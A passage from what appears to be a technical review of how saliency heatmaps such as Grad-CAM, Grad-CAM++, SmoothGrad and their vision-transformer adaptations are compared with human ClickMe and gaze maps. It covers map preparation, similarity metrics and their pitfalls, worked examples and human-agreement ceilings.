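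The more important argument is that $g\sum A$ is usually too small to move $\alpha$ far from 1/2. In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, this term was mostly between −0.2 and 0.15 for a sample image, so $\alpha$ stayed between about 0.48 and 0.53. Over 10,000 images, the values of $\alpha$ also clustered around 1/2. Rescaling the heatmap removes a factor of 1/2 that applies to every cell, which leaves Grad-CAM with positive gradients. The correction for small patterns disappears as well. In the example with 15, 4 and 2 cells, the Grad-CAM++ formula gives weights of 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50 when the gradients are 1, which is a real improvement over Grad-CAM. When the gradients are 0.01, the weights have a ratio of about 7 : 2 : 1, almost the same as in Grad-CAM.

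Lerma and Lucas also found a few extreme values of $\alpha$, down to −1.4 million, where $g\sum A$ was close to −2. These probably do no harm in a convolutional network, because feature maps that have passed through a ReLU contain no negative values. $g\sum A$ can then approach −2 only when $g$ is negative, and Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients.

To test the claim, they dimmed each image wherever the heatmap was low, ran it through VGG16 and recorded the probability of the correct class. They used the 4,219 images to which the network had originally given a probability above 0.5, and averaged the ratio of the probabilities between methods. With gradients of the score after softmax (the step that converts scores into probabilities), Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM by a factor of 1.27 and the positive-gradient version beat it by 1.25. With gradients of the score before softmax, which is the usual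 setting, the factors were 1.24 and 1.16. Positive gradients therefore account for nearly all of the advantage after softmax and about 70% of it before softmax. Results for individual images varied more. Before softmax, Grad-CAM++ and the positive-gradient version typically differed by a factor of about 1.5, in either direction.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that Grad-CAM++ preserved the network's confidence better than Grad-CAM on about 61% of images in Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs. When they added back the negative gradients that Grad-CAM++ leaves out, the figure fell to 26%.

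Grad-CAM++ can fairly be called "practically equivalent" to Grad-CAM with only positive gradients, but only on average and on VGG16, the one network Lerma and Lucas tested. When Grad-CAM++ and standard Grad-CAM get different ClickMe scores on a convolutional network, the most likely reason is that they treat negative gradients differently. Lerma and Lucas also found software in which the method called Grad-CAM drops negative gradients, so a researcher who reports using Grad-CAM may have run either version.

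### Gradient maps, plain and smoothed

Gradient maps skip the feature maps and work on the pixels directly. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one for each channel. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the usual way of combining them, which is to take absolute values and keep the largest:

$$R(u) = \max_{k}\left|\frac{\partial z_c(x)}{\partial x_{u,k}}\right|$$

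A high value in a gradient map means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. This sensitivity can differ from how much the pixel contributed to the score. If the network already detects an ear strongly, slightly altering the ear may hardly change the score, even if the ear contributed a lot to it.

There is no layer to choose and no coarse grid to enlarge. The cost is noise, because neighbouring pixels often have very different derivatives, and a speckled map matches a smooth human map poorly even when the speckles are in the right area. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, adds random noise to the image several times and averages the resulting gradients:

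$$\bar{g}(u) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial z_c(x+\varepsilon_m)}{\partial x_u}, \qquad \varepsilon_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

The SmoothGrad map depends on the number of copies $n$, the noise level $\sigma$, and whether the researcher takes absolute values before or after averaging. Derivatives that flip sign from copy to copy cancel if the researcher averages first, but add up if the researcher takes absolute values first. Blurring a finished gradient map also makes it smooth, but it does so by spreading existing values over nearby pixels, whereas SmoothGrad measures the network's average sensitivity across a family of similar images. A paper that reports "smoothed gradients" should state which method it used.

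### Which class, and which version of its score

If the network classifies a husky as a malamute, a heatmap for the predicted class explains "malamute", while the human map marks what is informative for "husky". A heatmap for the true class concerns the same class as the human map, but the network did not predict that class. Stefani and colleagues explain the predicted class, while Selvaraju and colleagues used predicted classes for one localisation test and the true label for another. The simplest solution is to keep only the images that the network classifies correctly, because their predicted and true classes are the same. However, this makes the sample easier, and a comparison between models has to use only the images that all of them classify correctly.

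The class score also comes in two versions. Softmax turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities $y_i$, and the gradient of the probability is

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x} = y_c \sum_{i \neq c} y_i\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}\right)$$

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the matching result for Grad-CAM. Before the ReLU, the after-softmax map is a sum of differences between the target class's map and each other class's map, weighted by the other classes' probabilities. If the target is husky and malamute is the only other class with a substantial probability, the heatmap is roughly the husky map minus the malamute map, and features common to both breeds cancel out. Using the score before softmax therefore addresses "Why Husky?", while using the score after softmax addresses "Why Husky and not something else?"

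*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) generally favours the gradient of the post-softmax probability over that of the pre-softmax score, but makes an exception for Grad-CAM. When the network is nearly certain, the gradient of the probability shrinks towards zero. Rescaling undoes the shrinkage, but rounding errors can still distort or erase the map.

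One objection to using the score before softmax is that it isn't tied to the network's behaviour. Adding the same quantity to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if that quantity depends on the image. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered a network in this way so that all its scores depended strongly on a single corner cell. The before-softmax heatmaps became badly distorted, while the probabilities and the after-softmax heatmaps did not change. Two networks that give identical answers to every image could therefore get very different ClickMe scores if their heatmaps are computed before softmax. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so extreme, but it doesn't rule out a milder version.

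### Layer, grid and sign

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend applying Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, where the features are most specific to object classes but still correspond to positions in the image. In their tests on ResNets, Grad-CAM became much worse at telling classes apart as they moved to earlier layers.

Late layers have coarse grids. VGG16's is 14 × 14, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, and ResNet-50's is 7 × 7, with cells of 32 × 32 pixels. Enlarging the 7 × 7 grid to the size of the image produces 50,176 pixel values from 49 numbers. A ClickMe player could paint a husky's eyes but not its muzzle, even when both fall inside one ResNet-50 cell. Two networks can therefore differ in their agreement with human maps just because their grids have different resolutions.

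The handling of negative values also affects how cells rank. In the worked example, the snow in the bottom right had a value of −0.02 before step 4. It ranks last of the four cells by signed value but second by absolute value, and step 4 ties it with its neighbour at zero. Absolute values are reasonable for gradient maps, where a negative derivative often means only that a darker pixel would raise the class score. In Grad-CAM, they would mix evidence against the husky with evidence for it.

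### Vision transformers

A vision transformer represents an image as tokens instead of feature maps. The standard ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and represents each patch as a list of 768 numbers, called a patch token. It also adds a class token, which corresponds to no part of the image. In each of 12 blocks, an attention step lets the tokens exchange information, and a small network then processes each token separately. After the last block, only the class token goes to the classifier.

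To apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer with 196 patch tokens, researchers drop the class token and arrange the patch tokens in a 14 × 14 grid that matches their positions in the image. Each of the 768 dimensions of the token vectors then serves as a feature map.

When a vision transformer classifies from its class token, a Grad-CAM map taken from the output of the last block is blank if its weights come from the patch gradients. Patch tokens can't influence the class token after the last attention step, so those gradients are exactly zero. The *cam visualization* documentation page for MMPretrain, a library of image models, warns against using this output and gives the normalisation step just before attention in the twelfth block as an example of a layer to use instead.

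Another way around the problem is to take the weights from the class token's gradient. *LeGrad* (2024) compares Grad-CAM on ViT-B with and without the class token in the gradient calculation and finds only a marginal advantage for including it. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) uses no gradients and applies the classifier's weights to the final patch tokens. The map is no longer blank, but it shows how each patch would score in the class token's place, and the real score did not depend on the final patch tokens. Cheng (2025) adds that these tokens go untrained for the same reason. Transformers that average their patch tokens, such as Swin, avoid the problem, and *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) points out that the exact decomposition for averaging networks also applies to these transformers.

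Even with the right shape, a vision transformer's heatmap can mean less than a convolutional network's. Attention mixes information between patches, so by the later blocks the token for a patch of snow may carry information about the dog's face. Patch tokens also contain negative numbers. In a rectified feature map, a negative gradient always marks a pattern that counts against the class, but a negative gradient multiplied by a negative token value counts in its favour. Grad-CAM++ is built on discarding negative gradients, so here it discards supporting evidence. Its simplified formula for $\alpha$ is also invalid, because attention is neither linear nor a ReLU. Very large $\alpha$s can now occur at positive gradients. These problems may help explain why Grad-CAM++ scored far below Grad-CAM in rank correlation when Echevarrieta-Catalan and colleagues applied both to a vision transformer.

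*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how loosely researchers use the term "Grad-CAM". It identifies six places in each block where a heatmap could be taken and two ways of computing the weights. A model with 12 blocks therefore has 144 possible heatmaps for one image and one class, not counting raw attention maps. On a photograph of a terrier, some maps concentrated on the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Maps from intermediate blocks often looked more plausible than those from the last block.

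Of the 175 papers audited, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and just 26 justified their adaptation or cited work that did. The search covered only a few open-access venues, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. This is a serious problem for measuring human agreement, because a researcher who tries several blocks and keeps the most convincing heatmap has selected for resemblance to human expectations, which is what the ClickMe score is supposed to measure.

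### What a report must state

Someone who wants to reproduce a heatmap needs the following settings.

- **Model:** the architecture, the exact set of trained weights, and the size and preprocessing of the input images.
- **Method:** the software and its version, and whether it discards negative gradients before averaging.
- **Class:** predicted or true, and what happened to misclassified images.
- **Score:** before or after softmax.
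- **Layer:** its exact name and the size of its grid.
- **Transformer details:** the place within the block, the treatment of the class token, the source of the weights, and how the researchers combined parallel attention maps if they used any.
- **Sign:** positive part, signed or absolute values, and for gradient maps the rule for combining colour channels.
- **Smoothing:** the number of noisy copies and the noise level, or the width of the blur.
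- **Enlargement:** the interpolation method and the final size.
- **Selection:** which of these settings the researchers chose after looking at heatmaps or human maps, and on which images.

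## Preparing the two maps and choosing a similarity metric

A raw ClickMe map is a trail of square brush marks on a black background, and a raw Grad-CAM heatmap is a coarse grid of numbers with no fixed scale. Researchers have to bring both to the same size and a comparable range before they can measure similarity. This takes only a few lines of code, and papers often don't describe it. Echevarrieta-Catalan and colleagues, for example, give formulas for their three metrics, but their evaluation section doesn't state the threshold for Dice, the window size for SSIM or how they prepared the maps. Any of these choices can change which of two heatmaps scores higher.

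### Averaging and blurring

When several people painted the same image, the usual target is the average of their maps. Averaging removes some individual noise, so a heatmap will usually score higher against the average of five players than against one. A plain average gives more influence to players whose rounds lasted longer, because they left more paint. Dividing each player's map by its sum before averaging corrects for this. Echevarrieta-Catalan and colleagues instead drew unique images at random, which apparently left them with one map per image.

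Linsley and colleagues blurred the ClickMe maps with a 49 × 49 pixel kernel, whose width is the square of the bubble's 7-pixel radius. This rule works only at one image size. If the images were half as large, the radius would be 3.5 pixels and the rule would give a kernel about 12 pixels wide instead of about 25, which is half of 49. At other resolutions, it is better to scale the 49 pixels with the image, which gives 43 pixels for a 224 × 224 map. The paper doesn't specify the kernel's shape, although a flat square and a narrow Gaussian of the same width blur very differently.

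Eye-tracking research has a better reason for its choice of blur. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) follow the common practice of blurring with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is one degree of visual angle. That is roughly how much of a picture a person sees sharply at once, and it also allows for the tracker's error. The standard deviation was 35 pixels in their data, and 21 and 30 pixels in the two experiments of *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*. Bylinskii and colleagues warn that the amount of smoothing can change scores considerably.

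Blurring only the human map favours coarse heatmaps. For example, players might paint a husky's two eyes, at pixels 5 and 8 of a 12-pixel strip. One heatmap marks only those two pixels, while a coarser one marks all four from 5 to 8. The table gives their Pearson correlations with the human map, using a flat blur five pixels wide.

| Heatmap | No blur | Human map blurred | Both maps blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
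| The two eye pixels | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| The block from 5 to 8 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

When only the human map is blurred, the exact heatmap scores far lower than the coarse one, because the blurred target is brightest between the eyes. This can also happen with real maps, since a 43-pixel blur is wider than a 32-pixel cell of ResNet-50's last layer. Blurring both maps puts the exact heatmap ahead again, but by a smaller margin.

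The blurred heatmap is useful for scoring but shouldn't replace the original as the explanation. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* trained smoothing kernels and other adjustments to make heatmaps resemble human attention. For image classifiers, this raised the heatmaps' agreement with human attention but lowered their faithfulness to the model.

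### Resizing, scaling and thresholding

A researcher can match the sizes of the two maps by enlarging the heatmap or shrinking the human map. Stefani and colleagues enlarged the heatmap by bilinear interpolation, while Linsley and colleagues shrank ClickMe maps to the 14 × 14 grid of their network's layers. An advantage of shrinking the human map is that every heatmap value in the comparison comes directly from the network. Linsley and colleagues used bicubic interpolation, or bilinear on hardware that did not support bicubic. Bicubic interpolation can produce small ripples around a painted area, including negative values, which cause unpainted pixels to be ranked in an arbitrary order.

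Both maps must also cover the same part of the photograph. Many classifiers receive only the central 224 × 224 pixels of a 256 × 256 image. If the researcher shrinks the whole ClickMe map to 224 × 224 instead of cropping it the same way, the maps line up at the centre but are 16 pixels apart at the edges.

Several methods put the values on a common scale. Min–max scaling subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range, so the map runs from 0 to 1, but a single extreme pixel can squeeze all the others into a narrow band. Dividing by the sum turns the map into a probability distribution. Linsley and colleagues divided each map by its Euclidean length when they trained networks on ClickMe. Stefani and colleagues set negative values to zero, applied min–max scaling and then divided by the sum.

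None of these methods works on a blank heatmap, which Grad-CAM produces when all the evidence is negative. A blank heatmap's correlation with any other map is undefined, and software may silently drop the image. It is better to count such images and report how they affect the average.

Some metrics need a map with only two values, important and unimportant. A researcher can keep every pixel above a fixed value, such as 0.5 after min–max scaling, or keep a fixed share of pixels, such as the top 10%. With a fixed value, a diffuse heatmap keeps more pixels than a concentrated one, so the metric partly measures area. To correct for this in a test against object outlines, Linsley and colleagues thresholded two networks' maps at 0.5 and then equalised the number of pixels each map kept.

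### Correlation and the problem of tied zeros

Let $h_u$ be the human map's value at pixel $u$ and $s_u$ the heatmap's value, with means $\bar h$ and $\bar s$. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_u (h_u-\bar h)(s_u-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_u (h_u-\bar h)^2\,\sum_u (s_u-\bar s)^2}}$$

and runs from −1 to 1. Adding a constant to a map or multiplying it by a positive number has no effect. A few very bright pixels can dominate the result, so two maps that share one bright spot can correlate well while disagreeing about everything else.

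The Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank and then applies the Pearson formula. It ignores differences in contrast, because any change that preserves the order of the pixel values leaves their ranks the same. This makes it a good choice when the heatmap's scale is arbitrary, as Grad-CAM's is.

Its weakness is ties. A ClickMe map has about 74 bubbles on average, and even without any overlap these would cover only 22% of the image. At least 78% of an average unblurred map is therefore zero, and all those pixels share one rank. If a share $z$ of the human map is zero and the heatmap has no ties, the highest possible Spearman correlation is about

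$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1-z^3}$$

which is 0.72 for $z = 0.78$. Even a heatmap that ordered every painted pixel correctly could not score more. Blurring raises this limit by giving more pixels a value above zero, but it orders the newly filled pixels only by how much paint is nearby.

Ties can also raise a score. Suppose that the human map and the heatmap are both zero on the same 70% of the picture, and completely unrelated on the other 30%. Their Spearman correlation is

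$$\rho = \frac{3z}{1+z+z^2} = 0.96$$

A heatmap that separated the husky from the snow but ranked the parts of the husky at random would therefore look almost perfect. The same heatmap would score only 0.78 if it had tiny random values on the snow instead of exact zeros. Grad-CAM sets negative cells to exactly zero, while gradient maps rarely contain exact zeros, so Grad-CAM can score higher just because of its ties. A second Spearman correlation over only the painted pixels shows whether the heatmap also ranks the parts of the object as people do.

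Software can make this worse by ranking tied pixels incorrectly. They should all get their average rank, but a common shortcut, sorting twice, gives them consecutive ranks in reading order. The tied pixels in both maps then have ranks that rise from top to bottom, and this artificial similarity raises the correlation. If two maps each mark a different fifth of the picture, spread evenly from top to bottom, their rank correlation should be −0.25, but the shortcut gives about +0.33.

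### Overlap, distributions and peaks

Dice and intersection over union compare two regions. If $A$ is the region that the heatmap marks and $B$ the region that people marked,

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

IoU and Dice both run from 0 to 1 and rank any two heatmaps of one image in the same order, since IoU = Dice/(2 − Dice), but their averages over many images can produce different rankings. Both metrics use only whether each value falls above or below the threshold, and a threshold that selects a large area inflates them. Two random regions that each cover half the image have an expected Dice of about 0.50, while two that each cover 5% have about 0.05.

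Distribution metrics divide each map by its sum and compare the resulting shares, $P$ for the heatmap and $Q$ for the human map. The simplest is SIM, or histogram intersection, which adds up the smaller of the two shares at each pixel. *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how badly the heatmap accounts for the human map, and *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares both with their average $M = (P+Q)/2$:

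$$\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_u Q_u\log\frac{Q_u}{P_u}, \qquad \text{JSD} = \tfrac12\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

KL has no upper limit and becomes infinite if the heatmap is zero anywhere that people marked. Researchers avoid this by adding a tiny constant to the heatmap, but the size of the constant affects the score. If a tenth of the human map's total falls where Grad-CAM is zero, reducing the constant from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-16}$ raises the divergence by about 2.07. JSD stays finite without such a constant. With base-two logarithms it runs from 0 to 1, so researchers often report 1 − JSD as a similarity.

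These metrics differ in which mistakes they penalize. *A Deep Spatial Contextual Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Network for Saliency Detection* (2016) summarizes Bylinskii and colleagues as finding that KL and SIM penalize missed regions most, while Pearson penalizes misses and false alarms equally. Distribution metrics also penalize a heatmap only lightly if it spreads its total thinly over the whole picture, because such a map never misses any region completely.

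The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well the heatmap detects important pixels. It is the probability that a randomly chosen important pixel has a higher heatmap value than a randomly chosen other pixel, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Like Spearman, it depends only on order. When the important region is small, the AUC can be high even if the heatmap's top-ranked pixels are all unimportant. Suppose the husky's face covers 5% of the picture, and the heatmap ranks it below another 10%, all of it snow, but above everything else. The AUC is still 0.89.

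AUC has several versions that use different comparison pixels, so it matters which one is named. AUC-Judd compares fixated pixels with the rest of the image. *There is More to Attention* (2025) uses it, along with SIM, to compare transformer heatmaps with gaze. Bylinskii and colleagues describe AUC-Borji as drawing its comparison pixels uniformly from the whole image, which does not remove a central heatmap's advantage, although *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) chooses it partly to reduce the effects of centre bias. Shuffled AUC does address centre bias, by taking the comparison pixels from places people looked at in other images.

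The pointing game checks only whether the heatmap's highest pixel falls inside the human region. A random pixel succeeds as often as the region's share of the picture, so large regions inflate the result. Karagoz and colleagues propose a softer version for a human region $G$:

$$\frac{\sum_{u\in G} s_u^{\alpha}}{\sum_u s_u^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is the energy-based pointing game, the share of the heatmap's total that lies inside the region. As $\alpha$ grows, the brightest pixels count for more, and the result approaches the ordinary pointing game.

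All the metrics so far treat a near miss and a distant one alike, apart from the small tolerance that blurring adds. Moving a heatmap's bright spot from the husky's ear to the far corner doesn't change the score if people marked neither place. The earth mover's distance avoids this by measuring how far the heatmap's importance would have to move to match the human map. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the similarity measures for heatmaps, along with SSIM.

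### Structural similarity

SSIM comes from research on image quality, where it measures how much compression or noise has damaged a picture. It compares two images in small windows. For windows with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{hs}$, the formula is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_h\mu_s + C_1)(2\sigma_{hs}+C_2)}{(\mu_h^2+\mu_s^2+C_1)(\sigma_h^2+\sigma_s^2+C_2)}$$

The first factor compares brightness and the second combines contrast and pattern. The small constants prevent division by zero and are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for maps that run from 0 to 1. The final score is the average over all windows, which typically weight the pixels near their centre more heavily, as *DSSIM* (2022) explains. The score runs from −1 to 1.

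SSIM's design suits photographs better than importance maps. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) shows that the brightness and contrast terms depend on relative changes, which imitates human vision. The same difference in brightness therefore affects the score much more in a dark area. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) found low scores when comparing a black image with a nearly black one, even though people can hardly see the difference. *Optimization of Structural Similarity in Mathematical Imaging* (2020) notes that the contrast term is likewise more sensitive when the original contrast is low.

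Most of a ClickMe map is black. Where both maps are exactly zero, a window scores 1. If the heatmap has an even value of 0.05 there instead, the window scores

$$\frac{0.0001}{0.05^2+0.0001} \approx 0.04$$

If such windows make up 60% of the picture, they contribute 0.60 to the average when the heatmap's background is black, but about 0.02 when it is very dark grey. A method can therefore raise its SSIM a lot just by setting its background to zero.

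### One human map and two heatmaps

A 3 × 3 example shows how much the metric and the preparation matter. The human map $H$ contains each number from 1 to 9 once. Heatmap $S$ ranks the cells in the same order, but its values double from each rank to the next. Heatmap $F$ is nearly flat, and its small differences are unrelated to the human map.

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2&6&3\\5&9&8\\1&7&4\end{pmatrix},\quad S = \begin{pmatrix} 2&32&4\\16&256&128\\1&64&8\end{pmatrix},\quad F = \begin{pmatrix} 100&98&96\\104&101&97\\102&103&99\end{pmatrix}$$

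$S$ has the same ranks as $H$, so its Spearman score is 1. The squared rank differences between $F$ and $H$ add up to 120, so the Spearman score for $F$ is $1 - 6\times120/(9\times80) = 0$. The Pearson score is $1542/\sqrt{60\times58{,}367.6} = 0.82$ for $S$ and 0 for $F$. For AUC and the pointing game, the important region is the four cells with the highest values in the human map. SSIM uses one window that covers all nine cells.

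| Metric and preparation | Stretched map $S$ | Nearly flat map $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pearson | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Dice, top four cells of each map | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Dice, cells above 0.5 after min–max scaling | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 − JSD, each map divided by its sum | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 1 − JSD, min–max scaling first | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Pointing game | hit | miss |
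| SSIM after min–max scaling | 0.61 | 0.00 |

The nearly flat map, $F$, scores higher twice, even though the ranking of its cells is unrelated to the human ranking. At a threshold of 0.5, $S$ keeps only its centre cell, because its next highest value, 128, scales to 0.498. $S$ therefore matches one of the four human cells, while $F$ keeps four cells and matches two, which is close to chance. If the top four cells in each map are kept instead, $S$ scores higher.

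$F$ scores higher than $S$ on Jensen–Shannon similarity because $S$ puts half of its total in one cell, where the human map has only a fifth, while $F$ gives every cell about a ninth, which is never very far from the human share. Applying min–max scaling first stretches the small differences in $F$ to the full range, and $S$ again scores higher. Two researchers who both report Jensen–Shannon similarity could therefore disagree about which heatmap is better just because one of them subtracted the minimum.

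### A control for contrast

Taking the logarithm of every value in $S$ gives nine equally spaced numbers in the same order. After min–max scaling, the result is identical to the human map. The logarithm adds no information about which cells matter, but SSIM rises from 0.61 to 1.00, Pearson from 0.82 to 1.00 and Dice at the 0.5 threshold from 0.40 to 1.00. Spearman stays at 1.00.

A new heatmap method can raise SSIM in the same way, by changing the contrast and leaving the order of the pixels alone. A simple control separates the two effects for each image:

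1. Compute SSIM with the human map for the old heatmap and for the new one.
2. Sort the new heatmap's values and give them to the old heatmap's pixels, so that the old heatmap's highest pixel receives the new heatmap's highest value, and so on down. Pixels that were tied receive the average of their values.
3. Compute SSIM for this hybrid, which has the old order and the new contrast.

The difference in score between the old heatmap and the hybrid comes from contrast, and the difference between the hybrid and the new heatmap comes from marking different places. This control is most needed when SSIM rises but rank correlation hardly changes, as happened with the artificial astrocytes. It also works for Pearson, Dice with a fixed threshold value and the distribution metrics. It is unnecessary for Spearman, AUC, the pointing game and Dice at a fixed share of pixels, because contrast can't affect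 them unless it creates or breaks ties.

### Gaze on birds, chest X-rays and faces

Stefani and colleagues compared three networks with human gaze on three kinds of picture: ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-Base, and Vision Mamba, which processes image patches as a sequence. Their results include a real case of the flat-map problem. They also trained a second ViT-Base with nearly all its weights frozen. For ResNet-50 they used Grad-CAM and two related methods that weight feature maps without gradients. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map and records the effect on the output, while Ablation-CAM removes each feature map and records how far the class score drops.

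The human data differed a lot between the three sets of pictures:

- **Birds:** 25 people without expert knowledge compared two similar species, then had three seconds to classify a single photograph.
- **Chest X-rays:** one radiologist read 1,083 images, of which 107 were in the test set.
- **Faces:** 20 people looked freely at 120 portraits for three seconds each.

The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon similarity on the test images, followed by the average Pearson correlation.

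| Network and heatmap | Birds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.61 / 0.74 | 0.55 / 0.15 | 0.62 / 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.57 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.35 | 0.63 / 0.71 |
| ResNet-50, Ablation-CAM | 0.60 / 0.74 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.62 / 0.68 |
| ViT-Base | 0.54 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.16 | 0.54 / 0.46 |
| ViT-Base, frozen | 0.52 / 0.57 | 0.65 / −0.04 | 0.44 / 0.28 |
| Vision Mamba | 0.34 / 0.13 | 0.82 / −0.01 | 0.36 / −0.11 |

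The two metrics rank the six rows in almost the same order on birds, but on chest X-rays their rankings have a slightly negative correlation (−0.14). Vision Mamba comes first on X-rays by Jensen–Shannon similarity (0.8214) and by chi-square similarity (0.8742), a related measure with a maximum of 1, but its Pearson correlation with the radiologist's gaze is effectively zero (−0.0108). It was also the least accurate of the networks on these images, at 63.6%.

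Stefani and colleagues conclude that Mamba's heatmaps cover the right region but distribute importance wrongly within it. They show that two maps can share a region, have unrelated values inside it, and still score high on one metric and near zero on the other. But two maps that shared a small region and ignored the rest of the image would normally correlate quite well, because both would be bright in the region and dark elsewhere. The scores fit better with two maps that are both spread over most of the X-ray. Chi-square similarity is

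$$1 - \sum_u \frac{(P_u-Q_u)^2}{P_u+Q_u}$$

so a value of 0.87 means that the two shares are fairly close at nearly every pixel. For uncorrelated maps, a rough calculation suggests that this happens when each map typically varies by about a third around its own average. By the same calculation, a completely even heatmap, with no information about the X-ray, would score at least as high as Mamba's. Min–max scaling doesn't prevent this, because a single black pixel is enough to keep an otherwise even map from being stretched. Stefani and colleagues describe Mamba's X-ray heatmaps as highly localised in the examples they show, which is hard to reconcile with these averages.

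The published Jensen–Shannon figures have another problem. Under the formulas in the paper, Jensen–Shannon similarity can never be lower than

$$\frac{1 + \text{chi-square similarity}}{2}$$

For Mamba on X-rays this minimum is 0.94, but the paper reports 0.82. Of the 18 test results, 16 fall below their minimum. The numbers would fit if the software computed the divergence with natural logarithms, then subtracted its square root from 1. In that case the rankings would stay mostly the same, but Mamba's score by the printed formula would be about 0.95.

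The choice of metric also affects the paper's conclusion about frozen weights. Freezing raised the transformer's Jensen–Shannon similarity on X-rays from 0.48 to 0.65, which Stefani and colleagues count as an improvement in explainability, but the Pearson correlation fell from 0.16 to −0.04. The similarity may have risen simply because the frozen network's heatmaps became more diffuse.

### Which metric answers which question

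*Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era* (2018) notes that metrics for scoring predictions of where people look often rank models differently, and that two major benchmarks of the time used different versions of AUC for their official rankings. Bylinskii and colleagues recommend Pearson, or a related score that uses individual fixation points, when the maps are not meant to be probabilities. This applies to heatmaps, but the public ClickMe files don't contain individual clicks, so only Pearson can be used.

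For ClickMe, a sensible pair of metrics is Spearman with average ranks and Dice at a fixed share of pixels. Spearman covers the whole map and doesn't depend on contrast, while Dice measures overlap in the most important part, where Spearman's ties give little information. Researchers should choose the metric before seeing the scores, because choosing freely among nine metrics and several ways of preparing the maps will often favour the heatmap they prefer.

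| Question | Metric | What it ignores | What can inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the maps order the whole picture alike? | Spearman | Contrast | Shared zeros, ties broken in reading order |
| Do bright and dark areas rise and fall together? | Pearson | Overall scale and offset | One shared bright spot |
| Do the most important regions coincide? | Dice or IoU | Values on either side of the threshold | Large regions |
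| Do the maps look alike in local detail? | SSIM | Patterns larger than its window | Black background in both maps |
| Do the maps divide their total alike? | SIM or Jensen–Shannon | Distance between mismatched pixels | Diffuse maps |
| Does the heatmap miss anything people marked? | KL | Most false alarms | Diffuse maps, a large added constant |
| Do important pixels outrank the others? | AUC | Contrast, order within each group | Large, easy background |
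| Is the highest point in the right place? | Pointing game | Everything except the peak | Large human regions |
| How far apart are the marked places? | Earth mover's distance | Overall scale | Central maps, which are never far from anything |

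## Setting the floor, the ceiling and the statistical test

A rank correlation of 0.25 between a heatmap and a ClickMe map means little without a ceiling and a floor, which must be computed with the same metric, blur and images as the score.

### Two ceilings from one game

The ceiling of 0.58 comes from Linsley and colleagues, who picked two players at random for each of 10,000 images, blurred both maps and averaged the rank correlations. Fel and colleagues instead split all the players at random into two halves and correlated the halves' maps for each image. The correlation averaged 0.66 over 1,000 such splits.

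People did not agree more in 2022, since both figures come from the same game. The second is probably higher because a half can contain several players, and averaging their maps cancels some of their individual quirks. The Spearman–Brown formula, which *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) traces to two papers from 1910, predicts the effect. If single players correlate at $\rho_1$, the averages of two separate groups of $k$ players should correlate at

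$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\,\rho_1}$$

With $\rho_1 = 0.58$, this gives 0.73 for groups of two and 0.93 for groups of ten.

ClickMe has about 2.4 maps per image, so each half averages about 1.2 players, and the formula predicts a ceiling of 0.62. A ceiling of 0.66 would need 1.4 players per half, or 2.8 per image. That is plausible, because images with only one map can't be split, and leaving them out raises the average. The two ceilings therefore probably describe the same level of agreement between people. Some of the match could be luck, because Fel and colleagues mention smoothing the maps for display but don't say whether they blurred them for scoring.

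The formula assumes that players are interchangeable. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) treats this assumption as only approximately true of its own raters, and ClickMe players probably differ in care and speed too. The formula is also only approximate for rank correlations, according to *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026).

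### A heatmap can beat the human ceiling

One typical player's map scores 0.58 against another's, and both maps contain quirks, so a heatmap that marked only what players have in common would score higher. In the survey study, which is from another field, one model exceeded the agreement between respondents on one measure. It correlated at 0.47 with half of the respondents, while the two halves correlated with each other at only 0.35.

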